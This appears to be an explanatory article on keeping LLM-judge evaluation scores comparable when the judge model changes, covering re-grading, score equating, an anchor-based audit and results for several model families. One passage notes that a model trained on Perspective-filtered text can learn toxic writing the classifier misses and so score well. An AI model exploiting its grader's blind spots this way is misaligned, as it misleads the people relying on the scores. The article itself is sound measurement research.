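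Old and new versions of the assessment have also run side by side. After a major redesign in 1984, a smaller version of the original continued as a separate long-term series, according to the National Assessment Governing Board. In 2004, when that series began offering accommodations to pupils who needed them, NCES ran a "bridge" test identical to the one from 1999 and used it to connect the results. Using two judges during an overlap period serves the same purpose.

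With such controls, human marking can stay fairly steady. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that accumulated drift moved pupils' results by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. By contrast, the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 moved essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000. These figures are not fully comparable, because a pupil's result can combine many questions. Measurement Incorporated also sells test scoring, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its scores are stable.

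### A consistent series can still be biased

The main objection to re-grading is that a single judge can still be unfair to some generations of models. The new judge may apply a different standard from the old one or give higher scores to the way newer models write.

A change in the standard is the easier problem. Suppose a developer required models to refuse questions on some topic in 2024 but wants them to give cautious advice in 2026. A judge with the 2026 rubric will mark down a 2024 model for refusing, as its developer intended. The re-graded series correctly compares the models by the 2026 standard, but it can't show whether each model met the standard of its day. The old scores are better evidence for that, which is one reason to keep both series.

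A judge's bias toward newer models can create a trend where none exists. Suppose that 60% of answers are acceptable in both years, and the judge passes 95% of the acceptable answers from either year. Because the newer models' style is more polished, it also passes 25% of their unacceptable answers, compared with 10% of the older models'. The old answers will score 61% and the new ones 67%, a gain of 6 points even though the models did not improve.

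There is some evidence that such uneven errors occur. Singh and colleagues found that specially trained judges did best on the kind of answers they had been trained on. In their survey, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and others that used it to grade finished models. A model trained on text that Perspective let through can learn to write the kinds of toxic text that Perspective misses, and Perspective will then give it a good score. Neither study tested whether newer general-purpose judges favour newer models in a re-graded series.

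Grading the same answers with a second judge from another company is a cheap first check. If the two judges disagree about the trend, at least one of them treats old and new answers differently. Saberidokht would not ship a product change based on a difference that reverses when the judge is swapped. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both judges may be biased toward the same style.

Human-scored samples from each period are a better test. The evaluator draws stored answers at random from every period, removes model names and dates, mixes them, and has the same people grade them all within a few weeks. Human grades collected during each test period would not work, because people's standards can also change, as the votes on Chatbot Arena suggest. The evaluator then calculates the gap between the judge's average score and the human average score for each period.

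If the gap stays the same in every period, the trend is unaffected. If it grows from 1 point to 7, as in the example of the polished answers, the 6-point gain comes entirely from the change in the judge's error. The samples would also show which kind of error had grown, which matters because overlooking faults in new answers requires a different remedy from marking down good old ones.

An 80% chance of detecting that 6-point difference would take about 425 human-graded answers from each period, according to the earlier formula for the smallest detectable change. With a hundred from each, the smallest detectable difference would be about 12 points. Human graders may also favor polished answers, especially if they can't check the facts. Giving them reference answers and time to use them makes this less likely but adds to the cost.

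## Can old scores be converted to a new judge's scale?

Evaluators may be unable to re-grade old answers because nobody saved them or they are too long to grade again. If the evaluators still have the old scores, a fitted rule might convert those to the new judge's scale, much as a formula converts Fahrenheit to Celsius.

Testing organisations call this kind of conversion equating. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The questions also changed, so the pupils may have been better, the questions may have been easier, or both. Equating estimates the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions and adjusts the scores for it.

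One way to compare the difficulty of two tests is to give both to the same pupils. If they average 72 on the old test and 77 on the new one, the new test is 5 points easier. Evaluators can compare two judges in the same way by having both grade the same set of answers, called an anchor set. This requires no human scores. Pupils get tired or practised during the first test, so half of them have to take the tests in the opposite order. Judges that grade each answer in a separate request don't have this problem.

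The old judge has to grade the anchors while it is still available. If the evaluator stores those grades with the answers, the new judge can grade the same answers years later. The evaluator can also use the stored grades to convert scores after a silent update to the judge, but only if they notice the update.

### Mean, linear and equipercentile equating

Suppose the old judge gives the anchors an average score of 6.0 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the new judge gives them an average of 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

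Mean equating subtracts the difference between the averages, 0.8, from every old score, so an old 7.5 becomes 6.7. This assumes that the new judge scores good and bad answers lower by the same amount.

Linear equating also adjusts for the difference in spread. An old score x becomes

y = new average + (new SD / old SD) × (x − old average).

For an old score of 7.5, this gives 5.2 + (1.2 / 1.5) × (7.5 − 6.0) = 6.4. Both scores are one standard deviation above the average on their respective judge's scale.

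Equipercentile equating matches positions in the ranking. If 84% of the anchors scored 7.5 or less with the old judge, 7.5 becomes the score that 84% of them fall at or below with the new judge. With F(x) as the share of anchors that score x or less, the rule is

y = F_new⁻¹(F_old(x)).

This rule can fit a curve, which helps if the new judge is stricter only in the middle of the scale. But it has to estimate many points on the curve from the same number of anchors.

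All three methods make a group of old scores look like a group of the new judge's scores. To predict the new judge's score for one particular answer, statisticians instead use regression, which multiplies the slope of the linear formula by the correlation between the two judges. If that correlation is 0.6, the best prediction for an answer with an old score of 7.5 is 5.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 5.9. This is closer to the new judge's average than the linear formula's 6.4, because part of a high score reflects luck or the quirks of one judge.

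Regression predictions are unsuitable for estimating a pass rate. They bunch around the average, so too few of them would reach a high pass mark.

### Two answers that both scored 7

Linear equating turns an old score of 7 into 6.0. Suppose the old judge scored two answers 7 each, and the new judge would give one a 5 and the other an 8. Both convert to 6.0, which is too high for the first answer and too low for the second. No formula that uses only the old score can distinguish them, because it would convert both 7s to the same value.

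The model of a judge by Zhang and Yang described earlier,

s = g(w · z + b),

shows how this can happen. Here z is an answer's standing on each criterion, w the weights the judge puts on the criteria, b a constant offset and g the step that turns the total into a grade. Imagine that the old judge grades research proposals by averaging soundness and novelty. A proposal with 4 for soundness and 10 for novelty gets 7, as does one with 10 for soundness and 4 for novelty. The new judge gives soundness three quarters of the weight and subtracts half a point. The novel proposal now gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 = 5, and the sound one gets 8.

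Zhang and Yang prove when a perfect conversion exists within this model. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a single positive number c, the conversion is

h(s) = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new).

This conversion reverses the old judge's grading step to recover the weighted total, then applies the new judge's grading step to that total. If the new judge changes the relative weights of the criteria, and the answers are varied enough, some pairs of answers will change order. Any conversion that keeps higher scores above lower ones will get those pairs wrong.

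The evaluator can therefore convert the old scores if only the offset has changed (a moved origin), but has to re-grade the answers if their order has changed. The evaluator should not use a judge whose g has become nearly flat (lost resolution).

### Three judges and their successors

Zhang and Yang tested which of these failures happen in practice, using 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had rated their soundness and identified their flaws. The anchor set had 48 proposals, of which 12 were clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

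The judges were downloadable models, so the researchers could freeze the exact files. They compared three pairs of announced releases, so this is another staged replacement and not evidence of silent updates. The table measures shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation. The wider pool had 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Pairs tied under new judge | Top 30% that changed |
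|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

It is uncertain whether the new version of Gemma is stricter or more lenient than the old one. The 95% confidence interval for its shift on the wider pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and on another set of proposals the new version was slightly more lenient.

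The average shift is not very informative for Mistral, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones. The model failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread, but 50% to 73% of the anchors still received the most common score. When the same model reviewed computer code, its scores did not collapse. An evaluator therefore has to check a new judge with the prompt and the kind of answer used in the evaluation.

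Some of the changes in the top 30% would have happened without a new version. When each judge graded the pool twice, 24% of the top 30% changed between runs for Qwen 3.5 and 29% for Qwen 3.6. Zhang and Yang estimate that the change of version added 12 percentage points to this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Adding each pair's noise back gives totals of 38%, 52% and 34%. Only the Qwen total matches the table, so the two calculations presumably used different proposals or different tie-breaking rules. The version effect is positive in all three cases, but this mismatch makes its size less certain.

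### How much a linear conversion repaired

Before seeing the results, Zhang and Yang required a linear conversion fitted on 24 anchors to remove at least two thirds of the average shift on other proposals. The conversion failed this test for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it turned a shift of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction.

For Gemma, the conversion made the shift 13 times as large. The old version gave every anchor a score between 6 and 8, so the anchors provided almost no information about the rest of the scale. The fitted rule was roughly 2.5 × old score − 11.7, which would turn an old 4 into −1.7.

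Fitting the rule on random samples from the wider pool worked better for Qwen. With 80 proposals, it typically removed 81% of the average shift for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma.

Neither conversion helped much with individual proposals. A linear rule, even when fitted on the whole pool, reduced the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores by only 7% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma.

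The two failures have different causes. The researchers compared each proposal's score difference between versions across the two gradings of the pool. For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the variation in these differences was chance. No conversion can remove that, but averaging several grades per proposal would reduce it. For Gemma, the correlation was 0.81, so the new version really did score particular proposals differently from the old one.

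The new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. A constant shift cannot represent this reversal, but a linear rule with a slope above 1 can, because it lowers low scores and raises high ones. Zhang and Yang's claim that no global map could represent the reversal is therefore too broad. A linear rule would have worked here if the old version had given the weak proposals low scores, but that version barely distinguished weak proposals from strong ones, so its scores did not contain the information that the conversion needed.

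The judges' written reasons also suggest that more than the scale had changed. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' justifications for proposals whose score moved by at least a point. The versions made substantially the same assessment in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked the comparison against human readers, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

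Giving both versions the same background facts did not bring their scores together either. The facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. But the background facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so better evidence, written by experts, might do more.

### An audit before the switch

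Zhang and Yang propose that evaluators run a check of about 200 calls on a set of anchors before adopting a new judge. The check covers three questions in a set order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge still tell answers apart? | One value makes up more than half of the scores, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
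| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less about the order than either does with itself | Re-grade, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the level moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass decisions | Calibrate by converting scores with the anchors |

The order of the questions matters because an average shift can appear in all three cases. An evaluator who converts scores first could end up using a judge like Mistral 3.2.

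The researchers then tried the audit on two dated snapshots from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, but it still separated clean proposals from flawed ones. With a pass mark of 6, the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass decisions. The audit therefore recommended converting the old scores.

Both versions then graded the 220 proposals in the wider pool. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed on 33% of pass decisions. Converting the GPT-5.4 scores with a rule fitted on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. The rule used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Some of the remaining disagreement was probably noise, since 18% of the proposals in the top 30% changed between two runs of GPT-5.5.

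The fall from 33% to 19% is the best evidence here that conversion can help, but the researchers had not planned to test the effect on pass decisions and calculated it afterwards. They had planned to measure how closely the top 30% under GPT-5.4 matched the top 30% under GPT-5.5. Conversion didn't change that measure, and couldn't have, because a rule that never reverses the order of two scores can't change who is at the top.

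### Thresholds set late and a question left out

The audit's thresholds have a similar weakness. Zhang and Yang say they chose them by convention but formalised them after they had data from all three families. Moving the 10% threshold anywhere between 2% and 12% would not have changed the recommendations, but three cases can't show that the thresholds suit other judges.

Mistral 3.2 was the clearest failure, but it only narrowly met one threshold for failure. It separated clean anchors from flawed ones by 0.24 standard deviations, just below the limit of 0.30. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the anchors, the separation fell below the limit only 51% of the time. The share of scores on a single value was a much more reliable sign of failure.

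The question about order is harder to defend. Zhang and Yang describe Qwen's change as mainly a moved origin, which would call for converting the old scores. They measure agreement on order with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.61 between the two Qwen versions, against 0.70 between two runs of the old version and 0.68 between two runs of the new one. By the audit's own rule, the order had changed and the evaluator should re-grade rather than convert.

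The same is true of the OpenAI pair. Tau was 0.66 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the wider pool and 0.82 between two runs of GPT-5.5. The researchers' preset rule for this test used only the separation of clean from flawed anchors and the disagreement on pass decisions. It left out order, which determines whether to re-grade or convert. The test therefore supports using the audit to detect a working judge whose level has moved, but it doesn't show that the audit can be used to determine when conversion is enough.

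As written, the question about order would lead to re-grading after almost any real change, because even a slight change in a judge's priorities makes two versions agree less with each other than two runs of the same version do. A workable audit needs a limit on acceptable reordering, and that limit depends on how the evaluator plans to use the scores.

### Choosing the anchors

The quality of a conversion depends on how well the anchors represent the scores to be converted. Suppose half of an evaluation's answers are refusals and half are advice, and a new judge scores refusals 10 points lower but advice the same. The average falls by 5 points. If three quarters of the anchors are refusals, the conversion will subtract 7.5 points instead of 5. For this reason, Kolen recommends making the part shared by two tests a "mini version" of the whole.

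Zhang and Yang's specially chosen set of anchor proposals overstated the shift on the wider pool for Gemma and understated it for GPT-5.5. They found that about 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a working judge if the set deliberately included both clean and flawed proposals. When they drew only eight at random, 62% of the samples lacked one kind or the other. Fitting a conversion takes more anchors than diagnosis does, and they have to cover the whole range of old scores.

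Anchors from one generation of models may not suit another. In the invented example used throughout, the old judge gave the old model 70% and the new model 78%, while the new judge gave them 64% and 74%. Suppose that the old answers are lost, so the evaluator uses the new model's answers as anchors. If the new judge makes no mistakes, as before, it passes 93.7% of the anchors that the old judge passed and 4.0% of those it failed. Applying those shares to the old model's 70% gives

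0.937 × 70% + 0.040 × 30% = 67%.

The new judge would have given the old model 64%, so the conversion makes the model's improvement look like 7 points instead of 10. This happens because the old model had more of the bad answers that the old judge wrongly passed.

The right method also depends on the number of anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a linear correction with a flexible one that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 anchors, the linear correction matched the distribution better and did equally well on individual answers. With 1,500 anchors, the flexible correction was better on every measure.

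A flexible method can work with fewer anchors when the scale is short. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used equipercentile equating to convert judges' scores to human scores on five datasets with five-point scales. The method cut the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and ranked first overall among 17 methods. With 200 anchors, the methods tested came within about 5% to 6% of their best results. In the essay study, however, equipercentile equating did worse than a simple shift with 100 anchors, probably because the essay scale had 26 possible totals and the anchors had to determine a much more detailed curve.

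An evaluator might convert scores from the first judge's scale to the second's, then from the second's to the third's, and so on. Kolen describes such chains for successive versions of a test. Each conversion adds error. If nine conversions each had an independent error of 1 point, the chain would typically be off by 3 points.

An evaluator can avoid the chain by keeping the original anchor answers and the first judge's grades for them. Every later judge can grade the same answers, so its scores can be converted directly to the first judge's scale. But after ten years the original answers may look nothing like those of current models, so it is safer to add a newer anchor set and check that both sets give similar conversions.

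### Freezing the questions

A related method from testing connects scores through the questions. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, apply it to benchmarks that gain new datasets over time. Their starting point is item response theory, which estimates the ability of whoever takes a test and the properties of each question together. The chance that a model answers question i correctly is

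P = e^(a_i · θ + d_i) / (1 + e^(a_i · θ + d_i)),

where θ stands for the model's abilities, a_i for how strongly success on the question depends on each ability, and d_i for how easy the question is.

Re-estimating everything whenever a dataset arrives would shift the scale, so old abilities could not be compared with new ones. Habba and colleagues therefore fix the values of a and d for selected anchor questions.

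1. Fit the formula to many reference models' answers on the first dataset.
2. Group similar questions, pick a representative one from each group as an anchor, and fix its values.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate only the values of its own questions and choose anchors from it.
4. Test each new model on the anchors alone, estimate its abilities and predict its score on all the questions.

The fixed-parameter method was tested on two collections of results, each covering about 400 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, its predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average. Averaging the scores on 100 random questions preserved the ranking of models almost as well. On six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.91 for this simple average and 0.94 for the fixed-parameter method. On the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice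 benchmark, both reached 0.98.

These datasets have answer keys, so the marking never changes. If a judge does the marking, a and d depend on both the question and the judge. For example, if a question depends on one ability, with a = 1 and d = 0, a model with θ = 1 passes 73% of the time. A stricter judge might lower d to −0.5, so that the same model passes 62% of the time. An evaluator who still assumes that d is 0 will attribute the fall to the model and estimate its ability as 0.5 instead of 1.

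Fixed parameters can therefore link old questions to new ones only when the same judge scores both. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to safety benchmarks by counting safe responses as correct answers. Its scores stay comparable only if the same judge, human or automated, decides which responses are safe.

One remedy is to give each judge its own severity term in the formula. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses such a formula for essays. Both judges have to grade some of the same answers so that the formula can distinguish low scores caused by a strict judge from those caused by a weak model. A single term per judge can correct for a uniform shift in strictness, but not for a change in which qualities the judge rewards.

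The method also needs many reference models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it became reliable only with about 100, far more than most judged evaluations have. The anchors also have to remain challenging. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that a fixed anchor set gives a poor estimate of a future model's ability if that ability falls outside the range of the models used to build the set. The paper generates new questions near such a model's limit and adds them to the scale.

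### Averages, pass marks, rankings and single answers

Conversion works best for group averages. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.6 between judges, a linearly converted score would typically differ from the new judge's actual score by about 1.1 points. Averaged over 400 answers, that error would shrink to about 0.05 points. With 100 anchors, uncertainty in the conversion rule would add about 0.1 points. A half-point rise in the average would therefore be clearly detectable. This assumes that the anchors are representative and that what the judge rewards hasn't changed much. For Gemma, even the average could not be reliably converted with 80 proposals, so an evaluator should test the rule on answers that were not used to fit it.

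Pass rates are the next best case. The evaluator can convert the pass mark instead of the old scores, so that an old mark of 7 becomes 6.0 for the new judge. This can keep the overall share of passes about right even though many individual decisions are wrong, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. The 19% disagreement that remained between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be far too high for approving or rejecting individual answers, where each decision matters by itself.

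A single conversion rule leaves the ranking of old answers unchanged, so it can't show how the new judge would have ranked them. The same problem can affect whole models. If one old model usually gives sound but unoriginal answers and another gives original but unsound ones, both may average 7 with the old judge and differ widely with the new one. Comparing a converted old score with a new model's score is reasonable only when the gap between them is large compared with the conversion errors.

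Conversion can also compress the scores of good models at the top of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) converted the scores of a strict panel of judges to match those of medical experts. This raised all the scores, but none could go above the maximum of 5, so the differences between models shrank.

If an evaluator has the old answers but can't re-grade them all, combining converted scores with some new grades can improve a ranking. Zhang and Yang simulated this with the Qwen judges, using 80 to 150 new grades. The resulting top 30% overlapped by 90% to 94% with the top 30% from full re-grading.

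Conversion helps little with single answers. The table shows the average difference, in points, between the converted old scores and the new judge's actual scores. Zhang and Yang fitted each conversion rule on 40 anchors and tested it on the other proposals.

| Conversion | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Linear | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Equipercentile | 0.87 | 1.33 |

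The best conversion improved accuracy for Qwen by 0.02 points, and every conversion made Gemma's scores less accurate. A low error can also be misleading. For Mistral, equipercentile equating cut the average error from 0.63 points to 0.06, because the new judge gave nearly every proposal the same score, so always predicting that score is almost always right.
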